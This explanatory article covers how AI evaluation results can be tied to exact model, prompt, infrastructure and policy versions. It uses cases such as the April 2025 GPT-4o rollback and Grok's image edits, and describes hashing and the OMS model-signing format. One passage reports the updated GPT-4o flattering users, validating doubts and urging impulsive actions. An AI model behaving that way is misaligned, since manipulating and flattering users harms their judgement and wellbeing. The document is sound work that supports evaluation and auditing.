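# Pinning and dating model and policy versions so that AI evaluation results can be traced

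## What does an evaluation result refer to?

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do, or how it behaves, under stated conditions. Developers run evaluations before they release a model and publish some of the results. Auditors, regulators and customers then rely on those results or run their own tests. Pinning a result means naming the exact version of everything that went into it, and dating it means showing when each of those versions existed or applied. Both practices come from ordinary software engineering. They are harder to maintain for AI systems that people use over the internet under a product name, because the company that owns the name can change the underlying system at any time.

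Suppose a developer reports that model M refuses 95% of harmful requests, and six months later a buyer asks whether this holds for the M now on sale. The developer may since have retrained the model, rewritten its standing instructions or loosened a filter without changing the name. The figure also depended on which requests the testers chose and what they counted as a refusal. Answering the buyer therefore requires knowing exactly what the testers measured.

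### The layers of a configuration

The *configuration* is everything that can change a result. On the model's side, *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) includes any component that may materially affect the behaviour under test. The weights are the numbers that training produces and that turn an input into an output. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the provider places before the user's words. A retrieval component fetches documents for the model to read, and tools let the model act, for instance by running code or editing a picture. Safety classifiers are separate programs, often smaller models, that block a request or a reply. Sampling settings control how random the choice of each next word is. The configuration also includes the serving software, which passes requests to the weights, and the hardware it runs on.

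That list covers only the system under test, but a result depends just as much on the test. The test includes a data set of questions or tasks and a particular version of the *harness*, the software that gives them to the model and scores its work. It also includes a grader, which scores each reply and may be a person, a simple program or another model. Finally, it includes a policy, the written or programmed rule that sets what counts as a pass.

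Made-up numbers for M show how each group can change the verdict. Suppose the testers sent 1,000 harmful requests and counted 950 refusals, and the developer's policy requires at least 95%.

- On the model's side, suppose a safety classifier accounted for 60 of those refusals, on requests that the model itself would have answered. If the provider switches the classifier off, the rate falls to 89% with the weights untouched.
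- On the test's side, suppose the grader counted every reply that opened with an apology, and 40 of those replies went on to give the instructions anyway. A grader that reads to the end finds 91%.
- If a new edition of the policy asks for 97%, the same 950 refusals become a fail, though neither the model nor the test has changed.

The serving layer is easy to overlook because buyers never see it. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for measuring business AI systems, measures the serving route because an advertised model name or context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) does not prove that the route can carry out the test. If the route cuts a task short partway through, the protocol records a failure of the system that a customer would deploy, but does not attribute it to the model's weights. If it is clear before the test starts that the route cannot run it, the protocol does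 not record a zero, because nothing has been measured.

### Words for fixing a version

A *version* is one state of a component that someone has distinguished from earlier and later states, usually with a number or date. Models, policies and test sets can all have versions. A *snapshot* is a model version that its provider says will not change under a given identifier; OpenAI's `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` is one. An *alias* is a model name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot, as OpenAI can with `gpt-4o`. A snapshot differs from an alias by the provider's promise not to change it, but Ristea and Mavroudis point out that providers offer no way for a later party to check that the configuration behind a snapshot has stayed the same.

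A *hash*, or digest, is a short value that a program computes from a file's bytes and that in practice identifies exactly those bytes. Changing one character of a policy document changes its hash. A hash does not show who approved the file; that requires a *signature*, a value made with a private key that shows the key's holder approved exactly these bytes. An *attestation* is a signed statement about an identified thing, such as "this model passed this policy at this time".

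A *timestamp* is a recorded time, and anyone with a computer can write a false one. A *trusted timestamp* is therefore a third party's signed statement that a hash existed by a given time. The file may be much older than the stamp.

These tools serve different purposes. The developer of M could publish a signed hash of the weights, and the buyer still could not tell whether the service on sale runs those weights or which system prompt it uses.

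### Stable references, bound and unbound claims

Conventional software security solved a version of the buyer's problem long ago. A record in the CVE system, the public register of known software vulnerabilities, lists which versions of a product have the flaw, and an audit of a device's built-in software cites the hash of the file the auditors examined. These references let outsiders work out whether a finding applies to their own copy, though they don't make the software safer. Ristea and Mavroudis aim to define what hosted AI systems lack by comparison.

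An identifier, *i*, is any name or code that a claim uses for a system. It serves only to let others find the system's configuration later. A *resolution*, *r*, maps each identifier to one configuration, or to a special value, ⊥, if there is nothing to find.

The reference is *stable* over a context *C* if the identifier leads to the same configuration at every observation in that context, meaning that there is a single *s* such that *r*(*i*; *c*) = *s* for every *c* in *C*. The context can be a stretch of time, a country, a group of users, or a combination of these. Stability is therefore a property of the identifier, the resolution mechanism and the context together, so one model name can be stable over an afternoon and unstable over a year. Git, which many programmers use to keep the history of their code, has identifiers with different degrees of stability. A branch name is designed to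 follow the newest work. A tag conventionally marks a fixed point, such as a release, but someone can move it. A commit hash always refers to the same commit, because Git computes the hash from the content.

A claim about the system is *bound* if the reference is stable over the context in which people mean to use the claim and the identifier leads to some configuration. The second condition is needed because an identifier that never leads to a configuration is also perfectly stable. A claim that fails either condition is *unbound*, meaning that a later party has no procedure that reliably recovers the configuration the testers evaluated.

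These definitions are somewhat loose. Ristea and Mavroudis ask for the *same* configuration throughout, but then call a reference unstable when the identifier leads to more than one *materially different* configuration. Read strictly, the first wording would probably disqualify almost every hosted model, since hardware and serving software are part of the configuration. They measured a backend code that OpenAI returned with its replies and found that it changed even under dated snapshot names. Under the second wording, someone has to decide which differences matter. Moving M to new chips may not affect a claim that it refuses about 95% of the time, but may invalidate a claim that it gives word-for-word the same answers. So whether a claim is bound seems to depend on what it asserts, as well as on where and when people want to use it.

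Binding is also separate from truth. Someone who says that M refuses 95% of harmful requests asserts that testers measured that rate on some configuration and that people who now use the name M reach the same configuration. If the developer has quietly edited the system prompt, the result may still be accurate for the configuration that was tested, and the new one may even refuse exactly 95% as well. The claim is still unbound, because nobody can establish any of this from the name.

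A claim can also be bound to an exact configuration and still be wrong. Suppose the developer fixes and publishes every layer of M, including hashes, but the grader is the careless one that stops reading at the apology. Anyone can then recover the exact configuration, but the claim about it is wrong, since the rate is 91%. Because the claim is bound, someone can at least show that it is wrong. If a second team reruns the test and gets a different figure, it can conclude that the first result was mistaken or that the two methods differ. With an unbound claim, the system may also have changed in the meantime, so the disagreement may never be resolved.

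A claim with an unstable reference is no longer useful to anyone who comes later, but by Ristea and Mavroudis's own account it can still be correct about the system the testers had. Their statement that such a claim "is not sound" is therefore stronger than it needs to be.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in its chatbot ChatGPT in May 2024. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company then made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, each with new training. It began rolling out the last one on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce this behaviour, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around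 24 hours.

Over those few days, the name "GPT-4o in ChatGPT" referred to the old weights with the old prompt, the new weights with the old prompt, and the new weights with the amended prompt. There was probably a fourth combination, since OpenAI's first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, listed further work on system prompts among the remedies. Even at a given moment, the name could refer to more than one configuration. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that on 29 April free users were already back on the old model while paying users were still waiting. Before the launch, OpenAI had also given the candidate to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups. In its statement, OpenAI told users only that they now had "an earlier version" and gave no identifier.

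An outsider who measured GPT-4o's character in ChatGPT in mid-April could not have known two weeks later whether the findings still applied. Ristea and Mavroudis write that the update made earlier evaluations invalid, but their own term "unbound" describes those evaluations better. They also call the update unannounced, which is nearly right. OpenAI concedes that it did not proactively announce the update and that its release notes contained too little about the changes. OpenAI's account covers ChatGPT and does not mention the dated snapshots it sells to programmers, so the episode is no evidence that those snapshots also changed.

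The case also shows that a result can go wrong even when it presumably refers to the right model, since OpenAI must have known which candidate it was testing. The data set had a gap because none of OpenAI's pre-deployment tests tracked sycophancy, and the graders disagreed. The automated evaluations generally looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the evaluation and A/B test results and launched the model.

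The release policy also mattered. At the time, OpenAI's launch-blocking safety evaluations dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and it used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to block releases. It later committed to treating behaviour and personality issues as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence against launch is qualitative. Under that policy, OpenAI might well have blocked the same model on the evidence it had in April 2025.

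OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user's earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Two people using the same weights and system prompt could therefore have seen somewhat different behaviour, and a tester whose account had no earlier conversations would have seen neither user's version.

### Grok's images, 2025–26

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), is available within the social network X and through its own website and app. In late December 2025, it gained an "edit image" button. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported many complaints that users were having Grok undress women and children in pictures. The change described in that account is a new tool, and an outsider could not see whether the model's weights changed at the same time.

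X then changed Grok several times without changing its name. It first limited image alteration to paying users, according to the news report *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. In mid-January X announced that it had blocked edits showing real people in revealing clothing, for paying users too. The German broadcaster DW quoted X's safety team on a further restriction, which used geoblocking and so depended on the user's location. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports measurements from before and after these changes. In a sample of 20,000 images that Grok's account on X generated between 25 December and 1 January, about half showed people in minimal attire. By 13–14 January the share was below 10%. Yet Grok's website and app could still produce far more explicit pictures than Grok on X, including full nudity.

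A statement such as "Grok no longer produces such images" was therefore neither simply true nor simply false in January 2026. It was more accurate for X than for the website, and for some countries than for others. These differences persisted in October, when *UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) described new limits on the standalone chatbot, including a ban on pornographic content for UK users.

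Ristea and Mavroudis hold that it remains unclear which model version produced the offending images and which version the company later deployed as a fix. The public record supports them. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* names the image generator as Aurora, and AI Forensics refers to Grok Imagine, but these are names of a model and a product, and neither identifies a version. There may, however, have been no corrected model version. The remedies X described are restrictions on an account, on classes of user and on places, all of which a company can impose without changing the weights. If X made only those changes, the model could have been the same before and after, and only a record of the whole configuration would show the difference.

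The official documents are no more specific. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (26 January 2026) announces a formal investigation under the EU's law on online platforms. It refers to "Grok's functionalities" as deployed into X in the EU and names no version. The Commission will examine whether X assessed and reduced the risks, and whether it submitted a risk report on these functions before deploying them, as the law requires when a new function has a critical impact on a platform's risks.

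Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the audit trail was "effectively broken", but the evidence shows only that outsiders cannot reconstruct what ran when. The Commission may be able to. Before it opened the case, it had ordered X to keep all internal documents and data on Grok until the end of 2026, as The Brussels Times reported in *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok*, and those files could contain the deployment history. In Britain, the media regulator Ofcom used its formal powers to gather extensive information on X's processes, but had not reached a provisional view by October 2026.

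In the European case, there may be few earlier results to check the deployed system against. Vergnolle (2026) found that Grok comes in three variants and that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed it. The source, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, is an opinion article from December that treats the investigation as still open.

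## What does a hosted model's name fix?

Programmers who build on hosted models have a more reliable identifier than a product name such as ChatGPT or Grok. They reach a model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, and each request includes a model name. Providers make promises about some of these names, and evaluators usually rely on those promises when they report which model they tested.

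### What providers promise

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes a more explicit promise than OpenAI or Google. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the model behind an ID stays the same for as long as the ID exists, and an updated version gets a new ID. But it can be hard to tell which names are IDs. Before the Claude 4.6 generation, an ID ended in a date, as in `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, and the shorter `claude-sonnet-4-5` was an alias for the most recent dated snapshot. From the 4.6 generation on, IDs have no date, so `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot even though it looks like the older alias. Anthropic says people commonly mistake such names for aliases that follow the newest version. Someone who finds `claude-sonnet-4-5` and `claude-sonnet-4-6` in an evaluation report has to know this rule to see that the 4.5 result needs a date as well as a name.

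Anthropic says it does not update "the weights or configuration" of an existing ID. It makes an exception for the serving infrastructure, which includes the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic. These are all part of the configuration by Ristea and Mavroudis's definition. Anthropic must therefore mean something narrower by the word, perhaps the settings it releases with the weights, but it does not define it.

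This exception matters most for safety results. The imaginary model M refused 95% of harmful requests with its safety classifier and 89% without it. A provider could switch that classifier off and still keep a promise worded like Anthropic's, because the ID would still point to the same weights. Anthropic says infrastructure updates cause occasional, minor differences, but it sets no limit on them. It also tells customers that if the model behind a stable ID starts to behave unexpectedly, an infrastructure update is the most likely cause.

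OpenAI announces changes to its aliases. Its *Changelog* records that on 13 January 2026 the company pointed `gpt-realtime-mini`, `sora-2` and several other names to snapshots from December 2025, and gave customers the dated names of the older snapshots. An evaluator who had recorded only the alias and the test date could probably still work out which snapshot they had tested. The alias `chat-latest` is harder to trace. It points to a model currently in ChatGPT, and OpenAI gave no dated name for the new model when it updated the alias on 24 June and 6 August 2026. OpenAI also calls `chat-latest` a snapshot while saying it will update the model regularly, so the word "snapshot" in a provider's documentation doesn't by itself guarantee a fixed model.

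OpenAI also changes the system behind a name without redirecting the name. On 13 March 2026, eight days after releasing GPT-5.4, it fixed a bug in the image encoder, the component that turns a picture into input for the model. It told customers that some image tasks might improve, but announced no new name. In January it had fixed an image model, `gpt-image-1.5`, that made edits at high fidelity even when the customer asked for low, so tests meant for the low setting had actually run at the high one. In February it made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by changing the serving software. It said the weights were unchanged, which doesn't establish whether the replies also stayed the same.

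Google promises less for its Gemini models. It says that stable models "usually don't change" and recommends them for most production use. Google switches names that end in "latest" to each new release, which can be stable, preview or experimental, and gives two weeks' notice by email. It switched `gemini-flash-latest` to `gemini-3.5-flash` on 19 May 2026, according to a copy of its changelog published by Tech Dev Notes (2026). Later readers who weren't customers at the time won't have the email, so they need a public entry like this one to tell which model produced a result reported for the alias.

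### OpenAI's backend codes

Outsiders have to take these promises on trust. The closest thing to a check was `system_fingerprint`, a code that OpenAI returned with each reply. OpenAI said the code identified the backend configuration that served the request, and advised developers to treat a new code as a sign that the system had changed. Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the code stayed the same under one model name.

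Between 11 March and 10 May 2026 they sent 69,600 requests, 11,600 to each of six names, in batches of 100. Every request in a batch had the same prompt, the same limit on reply length and the same seed, a number that fixes the starting point of the random choices. They set the temperature, which controls how random those choices are, to 0. All requests came from one American account at one network address. Since they had held everything on the customer's side constant, they reasoned that any variation in the code came from OpenAI's side.

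| Model name | Share of requests with the commonest code | Distinct codes |
|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` | 18.8% | 37 |
| `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | 14.8% | 77 |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | 10.2% | 129 |
| `gpt-4o` (alias) | 10.4% | 137 |
| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | 8.4% | 163 |
| `gpt-4.1` (alias) | 7.2% | 223 |

The alias `gpt-4o` shared 121 of its codes with the August 2024 snapshot, and `gpt-4.1` shared 156 with the April 2025 snapshot, as expected if the aliases pointed to those snapshots. The May and November 2024 snapshots shared no codes with any other name. So the code seems to depend on the model as well as the infrastructure around it, and during those two months an outsider could have used it to guess which snapshot an alias stood for. Ristea and Mavroudis say little about this use of the field, but it is probably the most practical one their data support.

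The figures are enough to establish their main conclusion, that the code is not a stable reference. Even the most common code covers less than a fifth of requests, so nobody can use a code to name the system they tested. Their stronger claim, that the serving configuration itself "both drifts and rotates continuously", depends on what the code stands for, and they acknowledge that OpenAI has not published its precise meaning. It might identify a group of servers, or a software release whose number goes up with every routine update. A release number could go through dozens of values in two months without any noticeable change in the replies.

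A new code therefore shows that OpenAI labelled something differently, not that the model behaved differently. Ristea and Mavroudis counted codes and report no comparison of the replies, which would also have required them to separate real changes from random variation. An unchanged code also does not show that nothing changed. If OpenAI leaves its safety classifiers out of the code, for instance, it could replace one of them without changing the code.

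OpenAI has also deprecated the field and does not offer it in the Responses API, its newer interface. Ristea and Mavroudis considered it the most detailed identifier that any provider supplied, so its removal leaves outsiders with less information.

### Faults under an unchanged name

Anthropic's own accounts of what went wrong with Claude are better evidence that a model's behaviour can change while its weights do not. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that degraded some of Claude's replies in August and September 2025, and attributes all of them to Anthropic's infrastructure.

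One was a routing error. On 5 August, Anthropic's router began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a much longer context window. At first this happened to 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, Anthropic changed how it spread the load across its servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Once a request had reached a wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

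How often this happened also depended on where the customer bought access. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, the share peaked at 0.18%, and on Google Cloud it stayed below 0.0004%. If an evaluator had sent Sonnet 4 1,000 test questions typical of the traffic in that worst hour, about 160 would have reached a wrongly configured server through Anthropic's own API, but no more than about two through Bedrock. The evaluator would have reported the same model version in both cases.

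A second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (words or pieces of words) that did not belong in the reply. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, and code contained obvious errors. The fault affected Anthropic's two Opus 4 models for four days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, but only on Anthropic's own API.

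The remaining fault had a cause far removed from the model's weights. For each token, a model computes a probability for every candidate, and the serving software picks at random from the most likely ones.

1. On TPUs, some steps of this calculation ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit. The steps sometimes disagreed about which candidate ranked highest, and the likeliest token could then disappear from the list.
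2. Anthropic had noticed the symptom in December 2024 and added a workaround.
3. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code, believed that it had removed the cause, and took the workaround out.
4. The workaround had also been hiding a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. Because of this bug, a fast approximate method for finding the likeliest candidates sometimes returned completely wrong ones.

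The bug appeared or disappeared depending on how many requests a chip handled together, and even on whether debugging tools were running. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it might also have affected Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, though it could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4.

It's less clear how much this undermines scores published at the time. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A benchmark average from late August 2025 may therefore be about right, but a claim about rare failures, such as that a model never switches language mid-answer, would be much less reliable.

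Users complained again in the spring of 2026, but this time the API was working properly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to changes in Claude Code and two related products. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium. From 26 March, a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for more than an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that set word limits for replies. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm from the instruction, but one test in a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three problems by 20 April.

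Two people could therefore have evaluated Opus 4.6 in March and named the model correctly, but measured different systems because one used the API and the other used Claude Code. The Claude Code version number would have helped to tell the results apart, since Anthropic ties two of the fixes to particular releases. Anthropic had a similar problem internally. Some of its staff used a build for testing new features instead of the public one, and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce.

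One outsider, Stella Laurenzo, saw the change in behaviour. She analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the model had moved from researching first towards editing first (InfoQ, 2026). The symptoms she reported closely match those in Anthropic's account, although Anthropic did not confirm everything she claimed. She could not have told from the model's name alone whether the weights, the prompt or the program around them had changed.

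### When a snapshot is retired

Even a snapshot that never changes is available only for a time. Once Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail with a 404 error, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Google Cloud describes much the same result for its retired models. Readers of an old evaluation report can still tell which model it names, but outsiders can no longer rerun the test.

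Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for image models and specialised variants, but preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI may also move faster for safety or compliance reasons. Google gives at least two weeks' notice for previews. It set a shutdown date of 5 October for `antigravity-preview-05-2026`, a preview with May in its name.

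OpenAI does not always seem to keep to its own minimum notice period. On 14 October 2026 it announced that it would shut down two GPT-4o snapshots and one GPT-4.1 snapshot on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, although these are general models, unlike its examples of specialised variants. The notice gives no reason. OpenAI had already scheduled the remaining GPT-4o snapshot, from May 2024, for shutdown on 23 October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. By mid-January, all four dated snapshots from the fingerprint study will be gone from the standard API. Nobody outside the company will then be able to repeat the study on those models, except perhaps some developers who, OpenAI says, may be able to keep access for longer by buying dedicated capacity.

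The May 2024 snapshot lasted about 29 months, but a snapshot's life can be much shorter. OpenAI released `gpt-5.2-codex`, a model for programming, on 14 January 2026 and shut it down on 23 July. A research group that tested it in its first week and took six months to publish would have left others almost no time to check the result. OpenAI's list of available models includes an optional shutdown date for each, so evaluators can sometimes find out in advance how long they have.

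Parts of the test can disappear as well. OpenAI used to let customers pin a prompt by storing it on its servers and calling it by an ID and version number. Customers also kept tests and graders on its Evals platform. OpenAI has scheduled both services for shutdown on 30 November 2026. It advises customers to move their prompts into their own code. An evaluator who cited only a prompt's ID will lose the record of what the model was asked unless they copy the text before the shutdown.

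Some of the loss is reversible in principle. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, so that it could make them available again. The blogger thezvi wrote at the time, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. Anthropic says it cannot keep every model running because the cost and complexity grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process under these commitments. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists limits on research among the downsides of retiring models.

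Preserved weights are useful for reproducing a pinned result but may not be enough. Only Anthropic, or someone it gives access to, could run them. The commitment covers weights, but a faithful rerun might also need the router, classifiers and sampling code of the time. Even if Anthropic has kept Sonnet 4's weights, it may be unable to recreate the service its customers used on 31 August 2025.

### The costs of staying pinned

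Pinning has drawbacks for people who run a product on a hosted model. A customer who stays on an old snapshot misses improvements, including fixes for safety and security problems discovered after release. If OpenAI had sold the sycophantic GPT-4o of April 2025 as a dated snapshot, customers pinned to it would have kept getting flattering responses after ChatGPT's users stopped getting them. Old snapshots may also get less attention from the provider. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says customers should move to active models for the best support and reliability.

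Missing fixes is a real drawback of pinning, though a smaller one than it first appears. When a provider improves a safety classifier that sits outside the weights, it can apply the improvement to old snapshots too. The gap in Anthropic's promise that allows such changes is awkward for evaluators but helps pinned customers, who miss only the fixes that need new weights.

FINOS, a foundation that supports open-source software in finance, answers the objection for banks and other financial firms in *AI Model Version Pinning*. It recommends pinning as a way to control when a change happens, and says this does not mean avoiding upgrades indefinitely. A firm should choose a version, record why, and approve it for a particular use. When a new version comes out, the firm should test it on its own tasks, including for bias and security, introduce it in stages, and keep a tested plan for going back.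 Meanwhile, it should monitor the pinned model for newly discovered vulnerabilities. A firm that does this seems better protected than one that follows an alias, because the alias can bring in a new fault as easily as a fix.

The plan also depends on the supplier. FINOS wants firms to obtain detailed release notes, advance notice, a chance to test new versions and an assurance that the supplier won't force updates on systems in production. OpenAI's correction to GPT-5.4's image encoder reached customers automatically, so firms could not test it first. A firm can go back to an old snapshot only while the supplier still runs it. When OpenAI pointed `gpt-realtime-mini` to a new snapshot in January 2026, it told customers that they could still use the one from October 2025. It shut the older snapshot down on 23 July, so a customer who found a problem with the new one in August could not go back.

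## How does a hash identify a model or a policy?

A dated model name is only as reliable as the provider's promise not to change the model it refers to. Someone who has the model's files can identify it without that promise by computing a hash from the bytes, and anyone else with a copy can repeat the computation. For a hosted model, usually only the provider has the files. But many developers let anyone download their weights, and many also publish their safety policies, so outsiders can often hash both.

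### What SHA-256 guarantees

A common choice is SHA-256, a hash function that turns a file of almost any length into 256 bits. People usually write the result as 64 hexadecimal characters (the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f). NIST, the US standards agency, publishes examples that programmers can use to check their software. For the text "abc", the correct value is:

`ba7816bf8f01cfea414140de5dae2223b00361a396177a9cb410ff61f20015ad`

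Every correct program gives this value for these three bytes on any computer, whatever the file's name or date. If a text editor adds an invisible line break at the end, the file has four bytes and an unrelated hash.

Two different files can share a hash, since there are more possible files than hashes, but with SHA-256 nobody can find such files in practice. To find a different file with the same hash as a given one, an attacker would have to try roughly 2²⁵⁶ files. Finding any two files that match each other takes only about 2¹²⁸ (3.4 × 10³⁸) attempts, because each new file can match any of the earlier ones. A computer that hashed a billion billion files a second would still need around ten trillion years to make that many attempts.

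The lower figure matters when the developer itself is under suspicion. An outsider trying to pass off altered weights as model M has to match a hash that M's developer has already published. The developer only has to prepare two versions whose hashes match each other, and could then give a well-behaved one to testers and the other to customers. Neither attack is feasible with SHA-256. In 2017, researchers produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function.

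Different hash functions give different values for the same file, so a record should name the function next to the hash. The software company Red Hat notes in *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) that model-signing software supports more than one hash function, including BLAKE2.

### From one file to a whole model

A model is usually a directory of files. One holds the configuration, others belong to the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), and the weights often fill several files because they are so large. According to Red Hat, Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, recommends pieces of around 20 GB. To identify the whole directory, the developer of M would proceed as follows:

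1. It hashes each file.
2. It writes a manifest that lists each file's path with its hash. The path is necessary because otherwise two files could swap names unnoticed.
3. It puts the manifest into *canonical form*, an agreed order and layout, so that every program produces the same bytes from the same list. It can then hash the manifest to get a *root hash*, a single value for the whole model, and it can sign the manifest.
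4. Later, a buyer who has downloaded M checks the signature, hashes the files on their own disk and compares the values with those in the manifest.

Red Hat tried this on one of IBM's Granite models. Verification succeeded at first, but it failed after the tester deleted the configuration file, even though the weights were intact.

A developer could also sign each file separately, but then users could mix files from different releases. A directory with M's old weights and its new configuration would pass every check, even though the developer never released that combination and perhaps nobody tested it. Packing everything into one file prevents such mixing but makes it impossible to check only some of the files, which a manifest allows. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group that works on AI security practices, explains that a site may offer the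 same model in several file formats, and a user who needs only one format can check just those files.

To check one file against a manifest, the user still needs the complete list of hashes. A *hash tree*, or Merkle tree, removes that requirement. Suppose a model has four files, A, B, C and D. The developer hashes each one, joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the result, and does the same with C and D. It then joins the two new values and hashes them to get the root. With H for the hash function and | for joining:

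root = H( H( H(A) | H(B) ) | H( H(C) | H(D) ) )

A buyer who trusts the root can check file C without having files A, B or D. Besides C and the root, they need the hash of D and the joint hash of A and B. They hash C, join the result with the hash of D and hash that, then join the new hash with the joint hash of A and B and hash again. If the final hash equals the root, C is the right file.

Each doubling of the number of files adds one value. For one file among 1,048,576, the buyer needs 20 values, or 640 bytes. The hashes in a flat manifest would take about 34 MB. For a model with a few dozen files, the saving is negligible. Trees are more useful for large data sets and for the transparency logs that help date a signature.

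### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

The OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format is a standard way to store a manifest with its signature. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) announced it in June 2025, two months after version 1.0 of the software that implements it. The manifest lists every file in the bundle with its hash, and the signature covers the entire manifest (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The bundle can include weights, configuration files, tokenizers and data sets. The format also has room for optional notes, but it did not yet fully support them when it was announced.

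An OMS signature is a small separate file, so developers can sign a model in any format without altering it. The file contains a statement with the hashes, written in the in-toto format that software developers already use for signed claims. An envelope holds the statement and the signature, and an outer bundle adds what a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a public key or a certificate. *Sentry* (2025) uses the same layers for both data sets and models, so evaluators could presumably sign their test questions this way too.

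Descriptions of the statement differ slightly on what its subject is. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the signing software, gives the paths and hashes of the individual files as the subjects. *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, ralphbean's proposal about storing attestations with models, gives the model's root hash as the subject of each attestation. The difference hardly matters for checking a download, since a changed file also changes the root hash. The root hash is more convenient for an evaluator who wants to attach a test result to a model, because it is a single value.

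OMS accepts several kinds of key:

- A *bare key* shows only that whoever holds the private key signed the manifest. The verifier has to find out separately whose key it is.
- A *certificate* connects a key to a name. It can come from a public authority or a company's own system, or the signer can issue it to themselves, in which case it proves little about their identity.
- With *keyless* signing, the signer logs in through a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, then issues a certificate for that identity which lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore also enters the signature in a transparency log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that users can still verify the signature after the certificate has expired.

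Anyone verifying a keyless signature has to specify the identity they expect. Otherwise they learn only that somebody with an account signed the files.

During verification, the software checks the signature against the expected key or identity, then hashes the files again and compares the result with the signed manifest. By default it should also fail if someone has added a file, but since version 1.1.0 users have been able to tell it to ignore files that the manifest does not list. This can be risky because an added file may contain code. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, point out that public model sites mix weights with code, and that malicious code can run while a program loads the model. A successful verification therefore gives less assurance when the user has chosen to ignore unlisted files, so a careful record would include the options used.

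It would also include the version of the verifier. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.0.1 fixed a bug that made the command-line tool also report a pass and return a success code when verification failed. An automatic pipeline that relied on this code would have accepted altered models.

### Who signs models, and who checks

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes the company as the first major model hub to do so. IBM signs Granite models, but its *Signature verification* still describes this feature as experimental and subject to incompatible changes. Signing is far from universal elsewhere. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that Hugging Face hosts more than 2 million models and that many repositories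 give little cryptographic assurance of a model's origin or history.

Signature checking seems to lag behind signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how servers fetch models before running them, found that operators still have to set up signature checks on downloads by hand. Red Hat sells software that can check signatures automatically before a model starts. NVIDIA's serving software, NIM, automatically compares downloaded files with known checksums, which are hashes used to detect damaged or altered files. This comparison doesn't check the signature, and NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* gives customers a separate procedure for doing so.

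The procedure has two weaknesses as a way to pin a model. First, in its worked example, the customer looks up which version of Meta's Llama 3.1 a software package tagged `latest` uses, then verifies those files. A later package with the same tag could use different files with an equally valid signature. Second, the customer downloads NVIDIA's certificate from the same catalogue service as the models, so attackers who took over that service might be able to replace the model, signature and certificate together. A customer who had kept an earlier copy of the certificate would be better protected.

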